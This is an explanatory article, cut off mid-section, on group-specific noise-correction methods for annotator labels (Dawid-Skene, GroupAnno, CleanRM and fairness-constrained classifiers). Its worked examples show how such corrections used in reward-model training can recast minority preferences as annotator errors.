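# Group-specific noise correction and minority preferences in learned rewards

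## How annotators' labels become a reward, and where noise correction enters

Group-specific noise correction is a family of statistical methods for cleaning up human-labelled data. Developers of machine-learning systems pay annotators to sort texts into categories or to pick the better of two chatbot replies, and annotators often disagree. A noise-correction method estimates how often each annotator is wrong, then reweights, removes or changes labels accordingly. Group-specific methods make this estimate for groups of annotators who share a trait such as age, race, gender or first language. The choice of method matters for language models because developers use these labels to train a reward model, whose scores for responses influence what the language model learns to write.

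Suppose a user types "I'm struggling with a loss" and a chatbot has two candidate replies. One speaks of the strength the user may draw from faith, and the other says that healing takes time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use this pair to illustrate two user bases with distinct values, one of which prefers the religious reply and the other the secular one. Put the pair in front of seven secular annotators and three religious ones, and the vote may well come out seven to three without anyone having misread anything. (Which trait divides people is a separate matter. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday prompts, preferences for traditional or secular replies varied widely within each country, and nationality explained little of the variation.)

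In a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, who had left office. The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user prefers that answer. An annotator who chose the first answer would simply have been wrong. Yet both disputes reach the training data in the same form, as a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply.

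### From comparisons to a trained model

Training from human feedback usually has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses written by people. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Last, they adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

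The middle stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. To fit the scores, developers start with the annotators' choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable. If annotators split seven to three on a pair, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

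The formula has no term for who is choosing. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so the three religious annotators count as random variation around a shared score. A pooled reward, meaning one model trained on everyone's comparisons, in effect fits the average of the annotators' choice probabilities. That average may not correspond to any set of scores. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), the pool prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. To fit these probabilities, each preferred response would have to score $\ln 2$ higher than the other response in its pair. This is impossible because the three gaps are all positive, while the gaps around a cycle of fixed scores must sum to zero.

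The size of a reward gap affects the finished language model. Developers typically maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the grieving user either of the two replies. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.85 gives the religious reply a probability of 30%, which is exactly its share of the vote. With $\tau = 0.1$, the odds against it are about 4,800 to one. But if a correction method has changed the three dissenting labels before training, all ten comparisons favour the secular reply. The best-fitting gap for this pair then grows without limit, and the data no longer show any preference for the religious reply, whatever the value of $\tau$.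 Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same comparisons, so the changed labels affect it too.

Still, annotators' labels do contain noise that needs correcting. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had one fixed preference per pair and departed from it independently, at the same rate in both sessions, that rate would be 20% (since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). With only ten participants, this estimate is rough. Some of the departures are slips that the annotators would correct on a second look. Others probably reflect near-indifference, because consistency was low where participants had first called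 a reply only slightly better.

### Error rates and the Dawid-Skene method

Correcting labels requires some measure of how each annotator errs. On a yes-or-no task, such as marking comments as toxic, two numbers are enough. Sensitivity is the probability that the annotator labels a toxic comment "toxic", and specificity is the probability that they label a non-toxic comment "not toxic". Someone with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 catches 95% of toxic comments but also flags 40% of harmless ones. Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, describe this as a model with two biased coins per worker, in which the true label determines which coin the worker flips.

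When there are more than two possible labels, a confusion matrix holds the same information. The invented matrix below describes an annotator who compares chatbot replies and is reluctant to say which is better.

| Label treated as true | Annotator picks A | Annotator calls a tie | Annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tie | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B is better | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

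Each row sums to one. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct answer, and the off-diagonal entries make up the error rate, which is the estimated probability that the annotator's label differs from the label the method treats as true.

"Treats as true" is a necessary phrase, because in most annotation work nobody has the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records, where many entries are subject to errors of measurement, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their procedure goes in a loop, which usually starts from a majority vote, as *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains:

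1. Guess the true label of every item.
2. Score each annotator against the guesses, by counting how often the annotator gave each label to items with each guessed label. This yields one confusion matrix per annotator.
3. Guess the true labels again, this time weighting each annotator's label by what the matrix implies about its worth.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

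In the third step, the probability that an item's true label is $t$ is

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of items whose true label is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ would give the label $y_j$ if the truth were $t$. Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a comment toxic, and a third who is right 90% of the time disagrees. The odds that the comment is toxic are $(0.6/0.4)^2 \times (0.1/0.9) = 0.25$, or a probability of 0.2. The consensus label, the single label inferred from all three, is therefore "not toxic", against the majority. Much of the method's appeal lies in cases like this one, where a careful annotator outweighs two careless ones.

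The calculation assumes that each item has one true label and that, given that label, annotators err independently. Independence allows the factors to be multiplied, since each annotator who agrees counts as new evidence. If one of the two weaker annotators had copied the other, the second factor of 1.5 would be dropped and the odds would be 0.17. *Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025), which applies the method to clustering algorithms instead of human observers, compares the independence assumption to the one behind the Naive Bayes classifier, which is rarely true in practice but often works well. It is harder to say whether the assumption works well for people who share an outlook and so depart from the consensus together.

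### Correction in preference training

Methods of this kind have now reached chatbot training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ran the Dawid-Skene procedure on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, with three labels: one reply is better, the other is better, or the two tie. They state the first assumption openly, that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison. They add that they do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer, and that the latent preference serves to combine conflicting annotations into one signal. That is a reasonable gloss, but it leaves the arithmetic alone. An annotator who departs from the inferred preference still loses reliability, which Huang and colleagues define as the average of the matrix's diagonal. (The reluctant annotator in the table would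 score 0.67; the mean on MultiPref was 0.646.)

The estimates then change the training data in two ways. First, Huang's team drops every comparison whose inferred label is a tie. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29% under the inferred labels, which the team interprets as ambiguity that the vote had hidden. But dropping ties could also remove pairs on which annotators firmly disagree, like the replies to the grieving user. Second, the team gives more weight to the remaining comparisons that have more agreement. Their formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators a weight of 0.51.

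The resulting models did better on standard tests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. When the team removed the Dawid-Skene step but kept the weighting, the win rate was 42.5%, so the inferred labels helped on this benchmark. However, the main results give only one win rate per model, which would not show whether a model had become worse for one annotator group.

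Correction can also enter the Bradley-Terry formula directly. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability parameter $\beta$ for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator has a 0.88 chance of choosing the higher-scored response if $\beta$ is 2, and a 0.55 chance if $\beta$ is 0.2. Some versions let $\beta$ depend on an annotator's demographic background.

A confusion matrix in the Dawid-Skene procedure can also cover more than one person. For a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identifiers, Huang and colleagues estimated a matrix for each of six annotation slots. If all members of an annotator group share a matrix, the same four steps produce an error rate for the group.

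### Annotator groups and described groups

Most research on "group-dependent label noise" comes from the literature on algorithmic fairness, where the group is usually the people a record or text describes, rather than the people who label it. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study error rates that vary with the true label and the record's protected subgroup. In their examples, other people make the errors that harm the group. Women and people on low incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses. Employers judge a résumé differently depending on the ethnic origin they infer from the applicant's name. People of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, but some US states have sent black men to prison on drug charges at twenty to fifty times the rate of white men.

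The mathematics also applies to annotator groups. In one example that Wang and colleagues construct, group A's labels are clean, while 70% of the true negatives in group B are labeled positive. If half of group B's records are truly positive, 85% will be labeled positive, and an analyst who knows the 70% rate can recover the true 50%. The same calculation works for a set of annotators who wrongly mark 70% of harmless comments as toxic. The general warning also applies to annotators, since assuming a single error rate for everyone is misleading when the true rates differ.

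The justification for correcting medical labels applies less easily to annotators' preferences. A tumour is present or absent whatever the doctor writes down, and correcting the label protects the patient's group from other people's mistakes. Correcting an annotator group's labels, however, discounts what the group's own members have said. Also, no later finding will show which of the two replies to the grieving user was the right choice.

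Work by Lazier and colleagues falls between the two literatures. They scored individual crowd workers on how differently they treated the groups described in the items they labelled. The items were defendants, whose reoffending the workers predicted, and comments, which they rated for toxicity. Both datasets had labels that the researchers treated as ground truth. Workers could be both accurate and biased, and removing the biased ones lowered overall accuracy and left some items without any label. The Dawid-Skene method helped very little. On the defendants it was right 66.3% of the time, against 65.8% for a majority vote, and the gap between described groups in the share of positive predictions grew slightly, from 0.166 to 0.183. However, the study measures bias towards the people described and doesn't take the workers' own race, age or gender into account.

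When a method reports a 20% error rate for an annotator group, that rate may measure mistakes or a different view. Each member might slip on one comparison in five, at random, and choose differently on a second look. Or the members might match the consensus label on four comparisons in five and make the same dissenting choice every time on the fifth, which always concerns religion. This second pattern is settled disagreement, and the group's choice is a minority judgment if the group is outnumbered in the pool. Correction brings the labels closer to what the members want in the first case, but further from it in the second. A whole group can still be consistently mistaken if annotators' labels are evidence about some fact, as in what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the evidence model.

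## The case for estimating error rates separately by group

Most annotators can be consistently wrong about posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that crowdworkers disproportionately labelled tweets in this dialect as toxic, although its speakers understand the same tweets as harmless. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) cites this finding as an example of label bias, a mismatch between true and recorded labels that differs by group. A moderation filter trained on such labels will tend to remove harmless posts by people who use the dialect. In this case, correcting the majority's labels protects a minority.

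An invented example shows how group error rates can help. Five annotators read a post in African American English, and three of them don't speak the dialect. Those three each flag 40% of harmless posts in the dialect as toxic, while the two speakers each flag only 5%. Every annotator catches 80% of toxic posts. The three non-speakers call this post toxic, and the two speakers call it harmless. If toxic and harmless posts are equally common, the odds that this one is toxic are $(0.8/0.4)^3 \times (0.2/0.95)^2 = 0.35$, or a probability of about one in four, so the post is labeled harmless. An analyst who assumed a single false-alarm rate for everyone would use the average, 26%, and get odds of $(0.8/0.26)^3 \times (0.2/0.74)^2 = 2.1$, or a probability of about two in three, and would label the same post toxic.

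The group error rates must be estimated from something other than the majority vote, though. An analyst who treated the majority's labels as true would conclude that the dialect's speakers miss toxic posts.

### What goes wrong without group error rates

Developers often try to protect a badly served group by adding a fairness constraint to a classifier's training. One common constraint requires equal true positive rates, meaning the classifier must correctly label the same share of truly positive people in every group. Wang and colleagues show that this can backfire when the recorded labels are wrong at different rates in different groups.

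In their example, group A has clean labels, while 70% of group B's true negatives are recorded as positive. The groups are otherwise alike, each with four equally common types of people, two truly positive and two truly negative. A classifier that is right about everyone has a true positive rate of 100% in group A. But if group B has 400 people, 340 are recorded as positive and the classifier labels only 200 of them positive, so its measured rate there is 59% and it appears to discriminate. To equalise the measured rates, a classifier has to label as many negative types positive as positive types. Every classifier that does so is right about exactly half of group A, even though a perfect one was available for that group.

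Wang and colleagues prove a general version. If two groups are identical except that one has clean labels and the other has errors at the same rate in both directions, requiring equal true positive rates makes the classifier uninformative, so that it labels truly positive and truly negative cases positive equally often. They also tested the constraint on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, by flipping 30% of the women's labels and none of the men's. The constraint lowered accuracy more for the men, whose labels were clean (from 80.4% to 73.0%), than for the women (from 91.6% to 88.3%). It also raised the share of truly negative men whom the classifier labelled positive from 47% to 84%.

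A classifier can also seem fair when it isn't. Equal odds is a stricter constraint that requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Suppose a classifier meets it on the recorded labels, with the measured rates $\widetilde{\text{TPR}}$ and $\widetilde{\text{FPR}}$ in both groups. Let $\epsilon_z^+$ be the share of group $z$'s true positives that carry a negative label. Wang and colleagues derive the gap in real true positive rates between groups $z$ and $z'$:

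$$|\text{TPR}_z - \text{TPR}_{z'}| = |\widetilde{\text{TPR}} - \widetilde{\text{FPR}}| \cdot |\epsilon_z^+ - \epsilon_{z'}^+|$$

If the measured rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and 30% of positives are missed in one group and 10% in the other, the hidden gap is $(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.12$. The formula implies that the hidden gap is larger for a classifier that fits the recorded labels better.

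This formula makes the strong assumption that the classifier's output is related to the true label only through the recorded one. A classifier that predicts the true label despite the noise violates this assumption, but the main conclusion holds without it. Recorded positives are a mixture of truly positive and truly negative examples, in proportions that depend on the error rates. If two groups have the same share of truly positive examples but different error rates, and errors depend on nothing else, no informative classifier can have equal odds on both the recorded labels and the true ones.

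Diagnostic errors that differ by group also distort risk scores. Doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men, and are more likely to mistake it for a mental health condition in women. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) use this example in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* to explain how such diagnoses affect a model trained on them. They want scores to have group sufficiency, which means that among people with the same score, the same share is truly positive in every group. Suppose half the men and half the women with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis. If the men's diagnoses are all correct but doctors miss 30% of the ill women, then 50% of these men and 71% of these women (0.5/0.7) are ill, so the score understates the women's risk.

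Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove that when error rates differ by group, a score that is sufficient for the recorded labels is generally insufficient for the true ones. If the rates are the same in every group, sufficiency carries over and no group-specific correction is needed. Their remedy penalises a model during training for any information that group membership adds about the true label beyond the score. Computing the penalty requires a confusion matrix for each group. In tests on eight datasets, the remedy reduced the sufficiency gap by up to 7.2%, a modest gain, without a significant loss of overall accuracy.

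### Changing the loss or removing the labels

Wang and colleagues instead change the loss, the penalty that a classifier receives for each wrong prediction in training. They adapt a corrected loss from earlier work on noisy labels and give each described group its own error rates. Write $\ell_+$ for the penalty if the true label is positive and $\ell_-$ for the penalty if it is negative. Developers see only the recorded label, so they need two substitute penalties, $\tilde\ell_+$ and $\tilde\ell_-$, that average out to the right one:

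$$(1-\epsilon^+)\,\tilde\ell_+ + \epsilon^+\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_+, \qquad \epsilon^-\,\tilde\ell_+ + (1-\epsilon^-)\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_-$$

Here $\epsilon^-$ is the share of true negatives that carry a positive label. Two equations with two unknowns have one solution:

$$\tilde\ell_+ = \frac{(1-\epsilon^-)\,\ell_+ - \epsilon^+\,\ell_-}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}, \qquad \tilde\ell_- = \frac{(1-\epsilon^+)\,\ell_- - \epsilon^-\,\ell_+}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}$$

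Suppose annotators flag 40% of harmless posts in African American English and miss 20% of toxic ones. The corrected loss on such a post is then $1.5\,\ell_+ - 0.5\,\ell_-$ if it is labeled "toxic" and $2\,\ell_- - \ell_+$ if it is labeled "harmless". The "harmless" label gets larger weights because it is more reliable. Of ten harmless posts, six will be labeled "harmless" and four "toxic". Their total loss is $6(2\,\ell_- - \ell_+) + 4(1.5\,\ell_+ - 0.5\,\ell_-) = 10\,\ell_-$, the same as the uncorrected loss from ten correct labels.

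The solution covers two classes, and more classes require inverting the group's whole confusion matrix. It also becomes unstable as the sum of the two error rates approaches one. If both rates are 45%, the divisor is 0.1 and a single label gets weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so a small mistake in the estimated rates has a large effect.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction by injecting errors into datasets at rates that varied by group and training classifiers under an equal-odds constraint. The table gives the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy, both measured on clean test labels.

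| Dataset | No correction | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, two groups | 8.4%, 76.1% | 1.5%, 81.2% | 1.4%, 76.0% |
| Arrest records, four groups | 12.9%, 53.7% | 0.9%, 65.7% | 2.5%, 58.8% |
| German credit, two groups | 2.7%, 70.5% | 11.8%, 68.5% | 11.1%, 71.5% |

The correction removed most of the unfairness on Adult and the arrest records, even when the team had to estimate the error rates. On Adult, however, the gain in accuracy disappeared with estimated rates. On German credit, the correction made the gap between groups about four times as large, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size, about 1,000 records. The team also injected errors that fit the method's assumptions, since they depended only on the true label and the group.

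Another way to use group error rates is to delete suspicious labels. In confident learning, developers train a classifier on the noisy labels and then look for labels that the classifier confidently contradicts. Li and colleagues do this separately for each described group, in a method they call Decoupled Confident Learning:

1. Train one classifier per group and use it to predict the probability of a positive label for each item, always on items that it did not see in training.
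2. Compute two thresholds for the group: the average predicted probability among items with a positive label, and the average among items with a negative label.
3. Remove items with a negative label whose probability is at or above the first threshold, and items with a positive label whose probability is at or below the second.

Suppose the average probability of being toxic is 0.7 for posts labelled toxic and 0.3 for posts labelled harmless. The method then deletes a post labelled toxic if its probability is 0.25 but keeps it if its probability is 0.4.

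Separate classifiers matter when the signs of a positive case differ between groups, as with hateful posts, which vary with their target. Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with two features, 70% of them from the majority group. The lines that best separated positives from negatives in the two groups were nearly at right angles. In the minority, 40% of true positives had a negative label, as if employers had passed over good applicants. In the majority, 20% of true negatives had a positive label. All other error rates were 5%. A single classifier mostly learned the majority's pattern, so ordinary confident learning missed many errors in the minority's labels. The decoupled version found a larger share of the errors and deleted fewer correct labels in both groups, with the greatest advantage for the minority. Li and colleagues report that it also beat competing approaches on hate speech.

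However, the simulated errors were random within each group and class. If annotators flag every post that contains a certain dialect word, a classifier for that dialect will learn to predict the flag from that word. It will then assign the flag a high probability for those posts, so pruning will not remove the wrong labels.

### Error rates for annotator groups

These methods sort items by the group they describe. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts annotators by their own group. Its data are Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten crowdworkers, with 3,591 workers in the toxicity set. On comments that both groups had labelled, native speakers of English flagged 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers flagged 11.8%. Women flagged 16.4% and men 12.1%. Annotators over 30 flagged 15.1%, and younger ones 12.5%. The same groups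 also flagged more comments as personal attacks and as aggression, and the language gap for aggression reached seven percentage points.

We can't tell from these figures which group is right. Non-native speakers may miss insults, or native speakers may be quicker to take offence. Liu and colleagues call the differences "group bias" and built a model, GroupAnno, to estimate and remove them.

GroupAnno gives each annotator a sensitivity and a specificity. In the 2021 version, each of these follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. For annotator $r$, the mean of the distribution is a sum:

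$$m_r = u + \sum_k e_k(r) + d_r$$

Here $u$ is the average for all annotators, $e_k(r)$ is the effect of belonging to the annotator's group for trait $k$, such as age or language, and $d_r$ is a personal adjustment. For instance, if the average specificity is 0.90 and the effects are −0.03 for native speakers and −0.01 for people over 30, a native speaker over 30 with a personal adjustment of 0.02 has a mean of 0.88.

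When an annotator has labelled very little, their individual error rate is hard to estimate, and their group's average is a better starting point than an average over everyone. Suppose an annotator has seen five harmless comments and flagged two of them. Those labels alone suggest a specificity of 0.60. If the group prior has a mean of 0.88 and counts for as much as 20 earlier comments, the updated mean is $(0.88 \times 20 + 3)/25 = 0.82$.

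The fitting procedure extends the Dawid-Skene loop by adding a text classifier. It starts from the vote, so that a comment which seven of ten annotators flagged has an initial probability of 0.7 of being toxic. Two steps then alternate. One updates $q_i$, the probability that comment $i$ is toxic, by working out the odds:

$$\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the classifier's estimate from the text alone, $a_i$ is the probability of the observed labels if the comment is toxic, and $b_i$ is the probability of those same labels if it isn't. The other step adjusts the classifier, the group effects and the personal adjustments to fit the new probabilities better.

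Starting from the majority vote matters for posts like those in African American English. If most annotators flag a harmless post as toxic, the first pass counts those who labeled it harmless as having missed a toxic post. When the same people label many such posts harmless, their group's estimated sensitivity falls and their labels lose weight. Later passes could reverse this if these annotators proved reliable on other comments, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

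The published version, *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2022), drops the Beta prior and uses the sum directly as the annotator's sensitivity or specificity. Liu and colleagues first tested GroupAnno on artificial data, with 40 simulated annotators and four labels per item. It estimated the groups' sensitivities and specificities to within 0.06. On one of two datasets, majority voting inferred 72.8% of the labels correctly, compared with 92.1% for GroupAnno. Most of this gain came from modelling individuals. Learning from Crowds, an older method that gives each annotator a sensitivity and specificity but ignores groups, reached 91.1%. Modelling groups as well added one percentage point, on data that the researchers had simulated with group effects.

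On real comments, the added benefit was similarly small. The toxicity classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, was 0.951 after a majority vote, 0.957 with Learning from Crowds and 0.962 with GroupAnno. The confidence intervals for the last two scores overlap.

A bigger concern is how Liu and colleagues obtained the test labels. Wikipedia comments have no true labels, so the team kept only test comments on which more than 80% of annotations agreed, and treated the majority's label as the truth. They reason, fairly, that these comments are less controversial. But with ten annotators, the rule removes every comment on which two or more dissent, and those are the comments on which group error rates could change the label. Where one annotator dissents, the team counts that annotator as wrong, so a method that correctly restored a minority's reading of the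 comment would score lower. The Wikipedia scores therefore measure how well a classifier reproduces near-unanimous judgments, not whether GroupAnno is right when groups disagree.

A second real dataset provides a better test. Five annotators labeled statements from meetings by whether the speaker was exchanging information, then discussed their labels for 762 of the statements until they agreed. The agreed labels are a more credible standard than a vote because discussion gives people a chance to fix slips. On the part of these 762 statements that the team used to check inferred labels, a majority vote was right 78.6% of the time, Learning from Crowds 81.4% and GroupAnno 82.5%. But with five annotators in total, the groups of native and non-native speakers each contain only a few people.

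### Whether better aggregation is also fairer

Lazier and colleagues found that more accurate methods of inferring labels can treat the described groups less fairly. On their toxicity data, a majority vote matched the reference labels 92% of the time, the Dawid-Skene method 93% and Learning from Crowds 95%. But the equal-odds gap between described groups was 0.016 under the majority vote, 0.051 under Dawid-Skene and 0.060 under Learning from Crowds. Classifiers trained on any of the three sets of inferred labels were 4.0 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained on the reference labels, and they were also less fair.

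This result counts against the usual aggregation methods, but it arguably supports estimating error rates separately by group. Both of the more complex methods assume that each worker has one set of error rates for all items. A worker who is careful about some defendants and harsh on others violates that assumption, and Lazier and colleagues suggest that this violation made the unfairness worse.

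Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) worked out when more annotators would help in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in the share of positive labels between the groups that the items describe. As a crowd grows, the gap in the majority's labels approaches the gap in the true labels, provided that enough annotators are competent. If the others might be wrong every time, competent annotators who are right 70% of the time must make up more than 71% of the crowd.

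Majority voting averages out annotators' independent errors but amplifies a bias they share. Suppose each annotator flags a borderline comment with a probability of 0.6 if it mentions a certain group and 0.5 otherwise, a gap of 0.10. The majority vote of three such annotators has a gap of 0.15, and with nine annotators the gap is 0.23. Both crowd sizes are realistic, since crowdsourced items usually have about three to ten labels.

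Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, takes the probabilities from any aggregation method and moves the cut-off for each described group until the parity gap is small enough. With two groups of equal size, for example, it might require a probability of 0.6 for a positive label in one group and 0.4 in the other. On the two datasets that Lazier's team used, it had a higher F1 score than an earlier method that flips labels to reach parity. Moving the cut-offs usually lowered accuracy somewhat, but not for majority votes about defendants.

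Checking demographic parity requires no true labels, which makes it convenient but also means it can't replace error rates. If comments that mention one group really are toxic more often, FairCrowd will introduce errors to equalise the share labelled toxic across groups.

The experiments also suggest that estimating too many rates can make results worse. Singer and colleagues gave each annotator a separate confusion matrix for each described group. Even when they estimated these matrices from the true labels, a plain majority vote did better on the toxicity data, where annotators were reliable but many had labelled only a few comments.

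### Clean labels in reward modelling

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the corrected loss to reward models. It uses ratings of single replies, such as likes, rather than comparisons between two. It assumes that each reply has a latent true preference of 1 or 0, which the observed rating sometimes flips. The loss has the same form as the one Wang's team used, except that the two error rates depend on the prompt and reply instead of a group. It does not use the annotator's identity.

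Noisy ratings alone can't determine a separate error rate for every reply, so CleanRM also needs a small set of clean ratings, which Pan and colleagues suggest getting from expert audits or repeated annotation. A small neural network proposes two rates for each reply: $\mu$, the chance that a true 1 appears as a 0, and $\nu$, the chance that a true 0 appears as a 1. These convert each observed rating $r$ into an estimate of the true preference:

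$$\hat r^* = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The network then adjusts the rates until the converted ratings resemble the clean ones for similar prompts and replies. It measures the resemblance with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the clean set is correct, this avoids GroupAnno's dependence on the initial vote. For posts in African American English, a few hundred labels from speakers of the dialect could be enough to make the correction shift ratings the right way, even if those speakers were outnumbered in the pool.

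SelectiveRM, a related method from Pan and colleagues' *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), does not need a clean set. It uses partial optimal transport, which matches only a chosen fraction of the ratings to the reward model's predictions. The remaining ratings, which contradict the consensus on similar replies, do not influence training.

To show the need for such filtering, the team ran a confident-learning tool on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The SHP figure is hard to accept as an error rate, because yes-or-no labels that were wrong 48% of the time in both directions would carry almost no information. The tool probably flags many ratings that are just hard to predict, including some on which people disagree because they have different values.

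CleanRM itself gives an example of this, in which two replies are both appropriate, but one offers practical help and the other emphasises empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues write that neither criterion is "universally dominant", and that annotators who value emotional support may prefer the second reply. Yet they assume that the true preference could favour practical help, and in that case they count those annotators' ratings as noise.

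Suppose ten people rate the reply about faith to the grieving user, and three like it. If the clean ratings come from secular annotators who dislike such replies, the method may set $\nu = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0$. Each like then becomes 1, each dislike becomes −0.43, and the average is 0, as if nobody had liked the reply. If the clean ratings come from religious annotators, the method may set $\mu = 0.7$ and $\nu = 0$, and the average of the same ratings is 1.

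## The case that correction records minority judgments as errors

CleanRM's clean ratings can come from the wrong people, but most correction methods have no clean ratings and derive their standard from the same annotators they correct. Liu and colleagues, for example, start GroupAnno from a majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that annotators with relevant lived experience may be very scarce on general crowdwork platforms, where a majority vote goes against them by definition. If these annotators consistently reject the consensus label, a correction method records their view as a high error rate.

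The damage depends on the make-up of the pool and the kind of correction. Simple arithmetic shows when a minority judgment survives.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical pool of annotators, 70% belong to group A and 30% to group B. Each annotator compares pairs of chatbot replies and chooses one reply from each pair. The two groups prefer the same reply in 80% of the pairs and opposite replies in the other 20%, say those about religion. Every annotator chooses their own group's preferred reply 90% of the time and the other reply by mistake 10% of the time, so the two groups are equally careful.

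1. The method takes a vote. If many people rate each pair, the winning label matches the shared view on the agreed pairs and A's view on the contested ones.
2. It scores each group against those labels. Members of A depart from them 10% of the time. Members of B depart from them on 10% of agreed pairs and 90% of contested pairs, so B's error rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$.
3. It turns error rates into weights. When an annotator is wrong equally often in both directions, each vote multiplies the odds by $(1-e)/e$, where $e$ is the error rate. On a log scale the votes simply add up, each with the weight

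$$w = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

4. It infers the labels again. A's votes now weigh 2.20 and B's weigh 1.05.

Suppose two members of A and three members of B rate a contested pair, each following their own group's view. If all five votes weigh 2.20, B's side wins by one vote, and the probability that A's view is the true label is 0.10. With the group weights, A's side has a total weight of 4.39 and B's side has 3.14, which raises that probability to 0.78. The label is reversed because the method treats B's different view as carelessness.

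This downweighting matters most when few people rate each pair. If five random members of the pool rate every pair, a simple majority vote produces B's view on about 22% of contested pairs, partly because members of A sometimes make mistakes. The group weights cut this to about 7%. They also cause some errors on the agreed pairs, because one member of A who is wrong (weight 2.20) now outvotes two members of B who are right (combined weight 2.09).

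In this pool, estimating a separate error rate for religious topics makes things worse. Such finer estimates would address Pan and colleagues' objection that older methods generally assume one noise rate for all samples, although some comparisons are much more open to dispute than others. But on the contested pairs alone, B departs from the label 90% of the time, so the weight of a B vote is $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. A negative weight inverts the vote, so when three members of B choose the reply about faith, the method counts this as evidence against that reply.

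In other cases, group error rates change almost nothing. If seven members of A and three of B rate the contested pair, B's view loses under any of these weights. The table shows the probability that A's view is the true label when every rater follows their own group's view.

| Who rated the contested pair | Equal weights | B's error rate set at 26% | B's error rate set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from A, three from B | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.99998 |
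| Seven from A, three from B | 0.9998 | 0.999995 | above 0.999999 |

In the second row, the method loses B's view because it assumes that each pair has a single true label. Removing the group error rates would not restore it. An ordinary majority vote has the same problem, so critics who object only to the group-specific part of the correction miss much of it.

### How a shared view breaks the independence assumption

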